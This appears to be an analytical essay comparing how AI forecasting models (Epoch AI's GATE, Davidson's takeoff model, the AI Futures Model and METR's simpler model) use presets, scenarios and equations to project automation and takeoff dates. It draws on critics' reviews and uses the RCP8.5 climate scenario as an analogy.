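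Even with all three switches on, world output grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this to the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

The research wedge on its own barely changes AI investment in 2025. Combined with investor uncertainty, it lowers investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. Most of the spending is still justified because the planner has a 50% chance of an enormous reward.

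Like a conservative preset, GATE B deliberately slows the model down, but it does so by adding mechanisms, so a user can see the effect of each objection. Someone who thinks investors are too cautious for GATE A to be realistic can test that objection with the uncertainty switch, whereas lowering the growth rate of investment would only assume that caution slows investment. All three switches slow growth, although some of the mechanisms that GATE leaves out would speed it up.

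### Why the switches are off by default

Potlogea and Ho reject the default's results, but say they left the switches out of it because they wanted to find out what a fairly standard growth model implies when it includes AI. Each obstacle they added to moderate the results would have brought them closer to choosing the answer themselves.

This is a good reason to publish the unadjusted run. If Epoch AI had added obstacles until growth in 2027 looked realistic, the result would have reflected only what Epoch AI already believed about that year. However, the sandbox opens with a run that its designers do not believe, and a visitor who has not read the documentation could easily mistake it for their prediction.

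Epoch AI tells users not to read any GATE run as its forecast. It calls the results "conditional forecasts", meaning they follow if the equations and chosen inputs are right. It recommends GATE for studying general patterns, such as whether growth accelerates before full automation, and considers the exact numbers much less reliable. It also expects GATE to give poor results after full automation, when the planner stops training AI because there are no tasks left to automate. In reality, better AI might still be valuable then.

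Potlogea and Ho conclude that AI could accelerate growth more easily than they had thought. The model supports this fairly well, because the result holds with all three switches on. It led them to think it is a mistake to be more than 99% confident that growth will, or won't, exceed 30% a year by the end of the century.

They also conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. They cannot fully explain why actual investment is so far below the model's $25 trillion, and they admit that investors may see important flaws in GATE. Since they do not trust the size of the $25 trillion figure, it is hard to know how strongly it supports investing more.

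### Scenarios with intervals inside them

Two months after releasing GATE, Epoch AI used the labels conservative and aggressive in a simpler projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It estimates how many notable AI models developers will train with more than 1e26 FLOP. Notable models include those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. The count matters to regulators because some laws single out models by training computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that could pose "systemic risks".

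The scenarios differ in three inputs, shown here with the resulting number of models:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest training run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's computation in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Total models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

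Each column also has a short explanation. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the computing clusters they are already building, but progress disappoints and spending levels off. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars within a decade, and developers avoid red tape to build faster.

Epoch AI treated three more inputs as random in every scenario: chip performance per dollar, the length of training runs, and how computation is spread across large and small models. This produces an 80% interval for the number of models in each scenario. The interval has an 80% chance of containing the true number if investment and the other two scenario inputs turn out as that scenario assumes. Epoch AI did not estimate how likely each scenario is, so the three intervals cannot be combined into one overall interval.

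Epoch AI built the scenarios around investment partly because it is easier to define and to express as a single number than how computation is spread across models. That spread affects the totals more than investment does, and using the pattern from a different year can change them by up to a factor of two. It is one of the largest sources of uncertainty, but it appears only in the intervals, not in the gap between the conservative and aggressive totals.

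Epoch AI was also willing to adjust these inputs when the results looked wrong, which it had avoided with GATE's default. Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed more electricity than seemed feasible, so Epoch AI cut the cost of the largest training run in 2030. It halved the aggressive scenario's figure, from about $2 trillion, and reduced the median scenario's by a third, from about $300 billion. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario would require about 700 gigawatts in 2030, when Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to have around 100. It calls this "plausible but unlikely". Epoch AI also compared two of the inputs with forecasts by 13 of its staff.

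The first models above the 1e28 FLOP threshold appear in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative. Even the conservative scenario has about 60 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who keep a fixed threshold will need to oversee many more models, and this holds in all three scenarios.

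## The storytellers' case: presets as outlines for written scenarios

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a history of the near future. He wrote 2022 first, treated it as settled, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and so on through 2026. He aimed for the most realistic detailed story he could manage, and admitted that the detail forced him to make a lot of it up.

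A story written this way is an unreliable guide to timing. One reader suspected that if Kokotajlo had worked in two-year steps, he would have told much the same story at closer to half the speed. The story also leaves out how large the changes are. When another reader asked what was happening to GDP, Kokotajlo answered that nothing interesting had happened to it yet.

A model run can fill these holes. For every year, it gives the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks AI can do and the output of the world economy, and these figures have to be consistent with each other. A writer who wants AI to do half of all AI research in 2027 can check how much computation this would take and whether any company could pay for it.

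### Kokotajlo's edited preset

When Davidson's model came out in 2023, Kokotajlo applied it to his own story. He loaded the best-guess preset in the playground and changed one input, with two more changes he called optional.

| Input | Best guess | Kokotajlo's value |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP |
| Returns to software research (optional) | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Effective FLOP gap (optional) | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs |

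With all three changes, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and a "singularity", or runaway AI progress, follows in mid-2028. The unedited preset reaches full automation around 2040. Kokotajlo thought the new run was close enough to his 2021 expectations that he tentatively made it part of the story.

The match is less impressive than it sounds. The published story stops in 2026 and contains no singularity date. Kokotajlo had meant to continue it to AGI but "chickened out", as he explains in the announcement of his later scenario, *AI 2027*. The run therefore matched a mostly unpublished expectation. His median date for AGI was 2029 when he wrote the story and 2027 by December 2022, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which his forecasting group, AI Futures Project, published in early 2026. His unfinished chapter for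 2027 had AI taking over that year. Any result between 2027 and 2029 would probably have looked like a match.

Someone free to choose the model's inputs can also nearly always find a set that produces the date they want. In Davidson's standard Monte Carlo analysis, the middle 80% of runs reach full automation at dates ranging from 2029 to 2100 or later.

Kokotajlo was not quite that free in choosing his values, though. He already had a training requirement of 3e29 FLOP in mind in 2021, two years before he could have known what date it would give. His 2.5 for software returns is the figure from image recognition before Davidson halved it. Davidson also advised a narrower gap for anyone who lowers the training requirement. Narrowing it is all but necessary, because with a gap of four OOMs, AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work would need only 3e25 FLOP. That is about ten times the largest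 training run Davidson knew of, and he had judged that even 1e27 would not be enough. A gap of two OOMs raises the figure to 3e27, which is consistent with his judgement.

The 3e29 figure also shaped the original story, so the story and the run are not independent. Their agreement means that Kokotajlo could add Davidson's feedback loop and investment boom without moving his dates much, but it is very weak evidence that the dates are right. To reach 2028 the way he did, one has to believe that AGI needs about three million times less computation than Davidson's best guess.

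A preset can also be held fixed while one input changes. Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report and argued for later dates, considered a case where extra researchers working at the same time add much less to progress. Under the best-guess preset, this delays full automation by five years. He defended comparing "worlds" this way, saying it isolates one variable. But the delay is shorter under the aggressive preset, which reaches full automation in 2027, and longer under the conservative one.

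### "Crunch time" and its three scenarios

In early 2025, johncrox, a user of the forum LessWrong, made a more ambitious attempt. *Takeoff speeds update*, subtitled "Crunch time", updates Davidson's model, derives three scenarios from it and narrates them. "Crunch time" is johncrox's term for the years between society waking up to AI and full automation.

The update changed two inputs. The first was the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs, which the original playground put at 2.5-fold a year and Epoch AI had found to be about twelvefold. The second was the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that can automate every task. Davidson had guessed this number directly, but johncrox guessed what AI could already do and estimated how much more compute full automation would take. In Davidson's model, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can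 do 20% takes about two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes four more. If the AI of late 2024, at roughly 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, full automation needs about 2e32.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
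| Both | late 2028 |

The 2.5% figure is the weak point, and johncrox admits it is hard to ground in data. The best evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. On its research engineering tasks, the leading AI of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers when both had roughly four hours. The post also contains a sanity check based on pay. If AI can do 1% of a researcher's core work, someone who earns $500,000 a year might pay around $500 a month for it, which seemed believable, even low. Neither argument is precise enough to favour 2.5% over 1% or 10%, and the scenarios use all three.

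| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research tasks that 2024 AI could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| FLOP gap from 1% to 100% of tasks | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Yearly growth in training computation | stays at about 4x | slows from 4x to 2.5x by about 2030 | slows from 4x to 1.5x by the early 2030s |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | stays at about 3x | slows from 3x to 2.25x by the early 2030s | 1.5x throughout |
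| Full automation | end of 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035–36 |

All four inputs push the date earlier in the aggressive case and later in the conservative case. The author calls the results "very aggressive" and "very conservative", but does not work out how much of the nine-year difference comes from each input. The aggressive case is only a year or two ahead of the central one, because a scenario written in early 2025 could not put full automation much before the end of 2026, while the conservative case is about eight years behind. The post's headline date, 2030, is a mean and falls two or three years after the central scenario's date.

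The three scenarios come from spreadsheets that extend the growth rates in the table year by year, not from the playground, where johncrox found precise adjustments difficult. The spreadsheets leave out the feedback loops, so AI does not speed up research until about a year before full automation. At that point johncrox adds the acceleration by hand, taking its size from a separate playground run in which effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in two years.

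This gives up some of the consistency that made a model attractive. The loss is probably small for the central scenario, because people still do most of the work in AI research through 2027 in the playground run. The author also calculates that AI trained in 2029 would have about 5e31 effective FLOP without any speed-up, and considers this enough for roughly full automation. That is a quarter of the stated requirement, but training runs grow so quickly that a factor of four matters little.

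The shortcut is harder to defend in the conservative scenario, where AI begins to speed up research significantly in the early 2030s, several years before full automation. The spreadsheet leaves out most of that speedup. In Davidson's conservative run, AI assistance shortened takeoff from 46.5 years to 27. The conservative date is therefore probably later than the one the full model would give with the same inputs.

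Dropping the loops also changes the effect of narrowing the FLOP gap. In the playground, a narrower gap delays full automation. The spreadsheets hold today's AI capabilities constant, so a narrower gap brings full automation sooner. In the spreadsheets, "aggressive" therefore means both a faster takeoff and an earlier date, which makes these scenarios easier to narrate than the playground's presets.

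### From numbers to events

Only the central scenario gets a full story. The other two are a few paragraphs each.

| By the end of | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI can automate over a third of AI research tasks and beats researchers on nearly every test from 2024 or before | AI can automate 10% of AI research tasks; early agents draft emails and prepare tax returns | No events |
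| 2026 | AI does most of the research for some papers, then reaches full automation | 20%; most of society wakes up to AGI; some industries lay off many workers and the public objects | No events |
| 2027 | | 50%; AI outperforms people at almost any mental task that takes less than a week | No events |
| 2028 | | Full automation; robotics is solved but robots are scarce, so people earn well by moving things for AI | No events |
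| Early 2030s | | | AI starts to speed up AI research significantly |
| 2035–36 | | | Full automation, in data centres that cost about $15 billion |

The spreadsheet provides the percentages and the computation. The author added the layoffs, tax returns and people doing physical work for an AI, which the spreadsheet doesn't include. The author labels the scenarios "highly speculative" and asks people to treat them as sketches.

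Specific numbers do make parts of the story possible to check, which a vague mention of enormous data centres would not. The central scenario needs data centres costing about $10 billion in 2027, and johncrox compares this with the $47 billion that Google spent on research and development in a year. A reader later suggested that the $10 billion figure was turning out too low, and johncrox agreed. The scenario had assumed that a single training run uses about half of a company's computing budget. But Epoch AI put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $400 million, when OpenAI's total computing bill for 2024 was $7 billion, so the true share may be nearer 5%. If so, a company's total costs would be far higher than the cost of the training run, and the comparison with Google no longer shows that the company could afford them.

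Scott Alexander made similar use of the wake-up date in Davidson's model. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he turned the model into a sequence of events for general readers and remarked that a wake-up around 2034 already seemed far too late. People with no opinion about the growth rate of chip research may well have one about whether investors have noticed AI.

However, events in the story cannot change the numbers. In the central scenario the public turns against AI in 2026, and johncrox writes that this might greatly slow the layoffs. But the backlash doesn't slow the growth of training computation or the improvement of algorithms in 2027, because the spreadsheet doesn't model politics. Kokotajlo's 2021 method is better in this respect. He wrote each year on the assumption that the previous one had happened, so a backlash in one chapter could delay AI in the next. A writer who starts from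 a preset has to rerun the model with different inputs after every important event, or accept that politics in the story won't affect AI progress.

The practical advice in *Takeoff speeds update* depends more on durations than on events. Crunch time lasts two to three years with the updated inputs and four with the original ones. johncrox therefore concludes that people worried about AI should have draft laws ready for when politicians start to pay attention, and should avoid desperate measures that would backfire if crunch time turned out to be longer. This is a sensible use of several runs because the advice doesn't depend on choosing one.

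### How readers take a named case

Stories seem to reach more people than spreadsheets do. One commenter was baffled that *Takeoff speeds update* had received a tenth as many votes as a fictional account of AI taking over within two years, and another replied that it is hard to empathise with dry numbers. The author suspected that the forum's ranking of posts explained the gap instead.

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo's group in April 2025, narrates the arrival of superintelligence month by month, supported by its own forecasting models. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

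When the group began drafting in January 2024, the year in the title was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. For Kokotajlo, 2027 was now only the mode, or single most likely year, which can fall well before the median when the rest of the probability is spread over decades. He considered setting the story a year later but decided that this would take too long and change little. Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is close to an aggressive case.

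Many journalists missed this. In December 2025 the group released a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), with a website that loaded a default set of inputs. As AI Futures Project complained soon afterwards, several newspapers made the same few mistakes:

- The Guardian and the Daily Mirror, among others, implied that the group had been confident about 2027.
- They compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median inputs, which made the change of mind look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.
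- They attributed the default run to Kokotajlo, although the inputs were Lifland's and a note in the corner of the page said so.

The group responded by making Kokotajlo's inputs the default. That fixes the attribution, but reading the default run as a forecast can still be a mistake, as it can with Davidson's best-guess run.

This is only a handful of articles, and their authors may have been careless. No experiment appears to have tested how people interpret presets in AI models, but there is some relevant research on other kinds of forecast. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people interpret forecasts given as numerical ranges. People differed substantially in how they thought the probability was distributed within the range. Some readers of "2026 to 2035" may therefore think every year is equally likely, while others assume the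 middle years are much more likely than those at the ends.

People tend to favour the middle of a range. In six experiments, psychologists showed 2,228 people probability distributions for quantities such as costs and asked which outcomes were "likely". People chose segments in the centre even when these had a low probability and the tails contained as much or more, and then overestimated the chances of what they had chosen. A label like "central" or "best guess" might well have the same effect. The outer values could also matter. Three other experiments found that people's idea of where a distribution ends affects their estimates across its whole range, most strongly near that end. If this carries over to AI models, a more extreme aggressive preset would make the central one seem earlier too, even if its date stayed the same. However, the participants saw whole distributions, while someone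 comparing three presets sees only three dates.

### The climate case that became a baseline

The longer record in climate science shows that a high case can come to be presented as a likely outcome. RCP8.5 is a pathway of future greenhouse gas emissions that researchers feed into climate models. Its designers meant it as a high-emissions case, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) explains, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual". Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, notes that this name suggests a likely outcome if the world makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics doubted that RCP8.5 was likely even then, because it requires a dramatic expansion of coal.

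Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, and argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. The replies show why the label "business as usual" was hard to give up. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, pointed out that a Wall Street Journal article had already used an earlier version of the argument to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label but did not think this achieved much.

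Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended the pathway itself in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that it matched total historical emissions to within 1% and was the best available match to current and stated policies up to mid-century, and they recommended it for estimating physical risk in that period. This is a good argument for using RCP8.5 to plan for 2050, but a weaker one for using it for later decades, where the critics' doubts about coal matter most.

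Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what a scenario is for. A high case is right for an engineer designing a sea wall, who wants to know how bad things could plausibly get. But if a government uses a high case to estimate how much good a climate policy will do, it will exaggerate the benefit, because the estimate depends on what would probably happen without the policy.

Aggressive AI presets can cause the same confusion. Davidson chose his aggressive values to mark the edge of what he found plausible, which suits the engineer's kind of question. The purpose of the three scenarios in *Takeoff speeds update* is less clear, because johncrox calls the outer two very aggressive and very conservative but also hopes that they capture "a range of likely scenarios". Under either description, the aggressive scenario is useful to someone who wants emergency laws drafted in case AI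 arrives in 2026, but someone deciding how much money to move from long-term projects to urgent ones needs to know its probability, and the post gives no probability for any of the three.

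## The critics' case: the equations matter more than the settings

All the presets of a model share its equations, so attaching a probability to each preset doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong. If AI progress doesn't follow those equations, the aggressive, central and conservative runs are all wrong in the same way, and running more of them won't reveal the mistake. Presets help with doubt about input values, which modellers call parameter uncertainty, but not with doubt about the equations, which they call structural uncertainty.

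*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, makes this objection in detail. The unnamed reviewer thought the report close to the best that anyone could do with this kind of analysis, and valued it as a baseline to criticise and compare with events. But the reviewer also warned that anyone who models something unprecedented has to choose the form of many equations, and that those choices "could just be completely off". The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft, computing or nuclear weapons. A forecaster in 1750 could have made fast, central and slow projections for canals and watermills, but all three would have left out these later technologies.

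### Disputed equations in the takeoff model

Davidson treats better algorithms purely as savings in computation. This works only if the old method could have produced the same result with enough computation. The reviewer's counterexample is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer compared this to moving from snap judgement to deliberate reasoning, and doubted that a measure of efficiency could capture such a change. If a model that answers immediately can't solve a problem at any size, the saving is infinite, and no value for software returns can represent it. The reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if one more trick of this kind had led to AGI within a few years.

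Kannegieter disputes the same premise but expects delay. He argues that more computation would never make the models of 2020 generalise reliably enough for safety-critical jobs. He thinks progress may pause until somebody finds a breakthrough, and that nobody can say how long that will take. Until then, AI would help people in most jobs without replacing them. Abandoning Davidson's premise therefore makes the date less certain without clearly moving it earlier or later. The conservative preset can't represent a pause, since it only makes the climb longer and slower.

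The reviewer also thought Davidson had combined chips and algorithms in the wrong way. In the takeoff model, an algorithm that is twice as efficient doubles effective compute in a training run of any size. The reviewer argued that the advantage of a better algorithm grows with the size of the run, so software should act as an exponent on hardware.

The main evidence was a comparison by Droppo and Elibol (2021) of two neural network designs for speech, the older LSTM and the transformer. The avoidable part of each design's error falls as a power of training computation, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. The two perform equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP, written here as *C*₀. Above that point, the computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer is

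*C*(LSTM)/*C*₀ = (*C*(transformer)/*C*₀)^1.18

where 1.18 is 0.197 divided by 0.167. The transformer's advantage is therefore its own computation, relative to *C*₀, raised to the power 0.18. At 1e24 FLOP, close to the largest runs Davidson knew of, the transformer is worth about ten times its computation. At 1e36 FLOP, his AGI training requirement, it is worth about 1,400 times. Someone who measured the advantage at 1e24 and assumed that it stayed constant would end up too low by a factor of

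(10³⁶/10²⁴)^0.18 = (10¹²)^0.18 ≈ 150

The reviewer thought an advance of this size might come every five to ten years. Three such advances before AGI would make the error a factor of several million, or more than six of the roughly twelve orders of magnitude that Davidson's model has to cover.

This calculation extends a trend in speech models far beyond any run that Droppo and Elibol could have trained. If the exponent is right, algorithms should also improve faster on harder tasks, but the reviewer admitted that one of the relevant datasets doesn't clearly show this. A playground user could add several orders of magnitude of software progress by choosing the aggressive value for software returns, but the value of better algorithms still wouldn't depend on the size of the training run. With software as an exponent, a boom in chip spending makes every algorithmic advance more valuable, which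 doesn't happen under any preset.

Another objection is that Davidson's model ignores the time between developing an AI system and putting it to use. He partly allowed for the difficulty of automating only part of a job by choosing a smaller FLOP gap. The reviewer agreed that such delays and a smaller gap both shorten measured takeoff, but pointed out that they can produce completely different paths.

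Runaway growth requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last. If the rounds take twelve months, six months, three months and so on, any number of them will fit into two years. But if organisations need at least three months to reorganise around each new system, the first ten rounds take three and a half years, and growth never runs away. Narrowing the FLOP gap doesn't impose such a minimum. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that the delays shrink to nothing as AGI approaches or to include them in the model.

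A commenter on Kannegieter's review found a similar problem in how the model handles duplicated research. The model raises each period's research to a power (0.7 in the best-guess preset) before adding it to the running total, so doubling the research effort adds only about 1.6 times as much. That is reasonable for twice as many people, some of whom will repeat each other's work. But if AI writes the code and the same researchers work twice as fast, there are no extra people to duplicate work, and the commenter thought the full doubling should then count. A user can change the exponent, but the same value applies to both extra people and faster work.

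No preset would fit the reviewer's own forecast. The reviewer saw a good chance of a much faster and earlier takeoff than Davidson did, because of algorithmic tricks that Davidson's model can't represent. If progress instead followed something like Davidson's equations, takeoff could be slower than he predicted, because he had probably underestimated the FLOP gap. Some of the evidence he averaged only sets a minimum. If one argument shows that the gap is at least three orders of magnitude and another shows at least five, the answer is at least five, not the average of the two.

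Some of the minimums might even have to be added together. Language tasks may span more than four orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error may need more than four on top of that, which would bring the total above Davidson's conservative value of eight. The aggressive preset might produce a date this reviewer finds believable, but it uses a gap of one order of magnitude, which the reviewer had good reason to think far too small.

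### Davidson's corrections by hand

Davidson acknowledged most of these limits. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report lists several, including that the model leaves out delays, doesn't include data as an input, and assumes AI improves smoothly as research continues. He kept the equations and tried to account for the limits by adjusting the Monte Carlo results by eye. He made short takeoffs more likely to allow for sudden jumps near AGI, which even a narrow FLOP gap can't represent, and made long takeoffs longer to reflect delays in training and deploying AI.

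| Percentile | Takeoff in the Monte Carlo analysis | Takeoff in Davidson's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

He raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years from 10% to 20%. At the slow end, the 80th percentile is about 30% longer than in the Monte Carlo analysis, and the 90th is 60% longer. The median barely changes because one correction shortens takeoff and the other lengthens it.

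Widening both ends is a sensible response to doubts about the equations, and because Davidson published both sets of figures, anyone can see how much he changed. But a model is useful mainly because people can trace a disagreement to a particular input, and they can't do that with the corrections. If they disagree about the chance of a sudden jump, they can only compare hunches. The playground's presets don't include the corrections, so a visitor who loads all three sees only what the original equations produce.

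### What no input can add to GATE

Epoch AI's technical paper, *GATE*, separates uncertain inputs from structural simplifications and warns that testing a range of input values can't fully make up for the simplifications. The model's three optional switches address some of these simplifications, but many remain.

GATE leaves out general technological progress. AI in the model never invents a better engine or a new drug that makes the rest of the economy more productive, which many economists who write about AI and growth consider one of its most important effects. Epoch AI left this out partly for mathematical reasons. Under many input values, growth would become hyperbolic, with output heading towards infinity by a finite date. The model's planner can't easily rank plans with unlimited consumption, so Epoch AI would also have had to add physical limits such as energy, waste heat and raw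 materials. This omission probably makes GATE's growth estimates too low.

Leaving out data probably has the opposite effect. In GATE, enough computation and good enough algorithms will automate any task, even one with hardly any training data. The shortage could be worst for physical work, where collecting data may mean running robots in the real world. Kannegieter made the same complaint about Davidson's formula for effective compute. He worried that AI-written text would make the internet a worse source of training data, and that copyright lawsuits would put some existing datasets off limits. A user could raise GATE's training requirement to represent scarce data, but the planner would then meet that requirement by buying more chips, which wouldn't supply the missing data.

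Even computation has limits that a single total can't capture. The *GATE* paper cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that moving data between chips could begin to severely restrict training runs somewhere between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP. With GATE's default inputs, better algorithms and extra computation on each task can supply at most 6.5 of the 36.5 orders of magnitude that AGI requires. The run that automates the last task therefore needs at least 1e30 actual FLOP, which is within that range, but GATE's planner can still train it by spending enough.

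GATE also leaves out competition, because one planner decides everything. It can't show a company with few rivals holding back a powerful system, or a company in a race releasing one early. The model has no wages, prices or interest rates either. Epoch AI regrets this because markets react to what investors expect, so comparing the model's prices with real ones could have shown early on whether the model was going wrong.

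Golub was more concerned about the input that sets how much human tasks hold back AI. A user can choose from a wide range of values, but that value stays fixed for the whole simulation. Golub expected the relationship between human work and AI to change. For example, an AI system that now does routine work for an experienced professional may later supervise that person or take over the job. He suspected that many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if this input could vary over time or between parts of the economy.

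GATE's list of tasks is also fixed, like Davidson's, so neither model can include new jobs for people or new kinds of mental work that only AI can do. Davidson's anonymous reviewer expected this AI-only work to become a significant part of the economy before full automation.

The omission that matters most to many AI forecasters is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms without needing more chips. This could happen inside one company while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in GATE can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the user lets the whole economy grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. They conclude that the explosion people usually have in mind isn't possible in the model. This is probably because the model's planner funds research out of world output and can immediately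 use better algorithms everywhere.

Greenblatt considered GATE's treatment of such questions "fatal". As far as he could tell, the equations in effect leave out AI that thinks faster or better than people. After some time on the website, he thought he couldn't make up for this by changing the inputs, though he wasn't certain. He asked for presets closer to his own views, but only "to the extent this is possible in the model". If GATE can't represent the mechanism he considers most important, a preset with more extreme inputs wouldn't have satisfied him.

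Potlogea and Ho reply that the criticism comes from both directions. Sceptics say GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the robots needed for manual work, and companies with enough market power to restrict output. Other critics say it is far too conservative because it has no software explosion and no general technological progress. Potlogea and Ho give this as one reason to take GATE's results seriously despite its flaws.

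The reply is a fair defence against the charge of bias, since Epoch AI evidently didn't leave out only things that would slow growth. It is a weaker defence of the results, because omissions with opposite effects cancel out only if the effects are about the same size, and nobody has measured them. A shortage of robots might delay full automation by years, and a software explosion might bring it forward by years, so leaving out both makes the range of outcomes look narrower than it is. Potlogea and Ho allow for this, since they expect every existing model, including theirs, to be wrong in important ways.

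### Models with other equations

If the equations matter more than the inputs, results should vary more between models than between presets of one model. Bio Anchors and Davidson's model provide the cleanest test because they use the same probability distribution for the AGI training requirement. According to Open Philanthropy, the median date for AGI is 2053 in Bio Anchors and 2043 in Davidson's model, so Davidson's changes make the date ten years earlier. Changing only the inputs can move the date at least as much, since the aggressive and best-guess presets that Kannegieter compared are 13 years apart.

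The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* has a different structure. It doesn't use a FLOP gap. Its authors estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed up the research. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do the work of the best human programmer at an AI company, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The next is an AI that is equally good at all AI research. The authors thought that people alone would need about 3.5 years to get from one to the other. They also assumed that AI makes research 5 times faster at the start of this period and 25 times faster at the end, rising exponentially as the work progresses. If *x* is the fraction of the distance covered, the time needed is

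3.5 × ∫₀¹ d*x*/(5 × 5ˣ) ≈ 0.35 years

or about four months. AI shortens the wait by a factor of ten, compared with about 2.5 for the whole of takeoff in Davidson's best-guess run. In the scenario, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder by nine months, from March to December 2027.

Much of this difference comes from measuring different periods. Davidson's period begins when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, whereas the *AI 2027* period begins when AI can outperform every programmer. Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year. He reasoned that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and that AGI would multiply the research effort by more than ten. The two approaches are therefore closer on this last stage than in their headline numbers.

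AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) combines previously separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the group now expects less help from AI before that point. In the new model, AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves as AI does. If each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than it makes further progress harder, software improves at an accelerating rate until it approaches physical limits.

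With Lifland's inputs, there is a 38% chance that better taste alone is enough to cause a software explosion. So in this model the inputs determine whether one happens, while in GATE the equations practically rule it out. The saved inputs represent Lifland's and Kokotajlo's views, not a fast and a slow case like Davidson's presets. Both still correct the results by hand, as Davidson did. They expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts, with medians of 2 and 1.5 years between full automation of coding and superintelligence.

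METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests a model without some of these mechanisms. The model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its result doesn't depend on fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, the two things that make the larger model fast. Even so, its median date for AI to do more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. According to METR, the larger model's fast timelines reach superintelligence around mid-2031. In most of the simpler model's runs, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035.

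| Comparison | What changes | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's aggressive and best-guess presets | Inputs | 13 years |
| Aggressive and conservative scenarios in "Crunch time" | Inputs | about 9 years |
| Bio Anchors and Davidson's model, medians | Mostly equations | 10 years |
| Old and new models of the AI 2027 group | Equations and some inputs | 3 to 5 years |
| AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model | Equations, inputs and milestone | about 1.5 years |

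The critics' claim is weak on dates, because changing the inputs moves the date at least as much as switching models. This comparison somewhat favours the inputs, since the outer presets are extreme by design while the figures for rival models are mostly medians. The recent models aren't independent of one another. AI Futures Project bases the timing of automated coding on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, so an error in those measurements could skew several forecasts at once. New evidence has also moved the dates without new equations. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months after the new model came out.

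The equations matter much more than the presets for the kind of future a model can produce. The AI Futures Model allows a software explosion at one company without an economic boom, but GATE doesn't. Whichever presets are used, the two models could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether governments would see the economy change before AI became extremely capable.

### When a setting can answer an objection

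*AI 2027* drew a version of this argument in an online discussion of its forecasts. One critic wanted the public write-up to begin with the assumptions that constrain the model most, instead of leaving them to the appendices. Another thought that work on input ranges now added little because a few assumptions had already determined the conclusion, such as that a software explosion is possible, that AI could enormously expand chip production, and that chips will keep improving at their historical pace.

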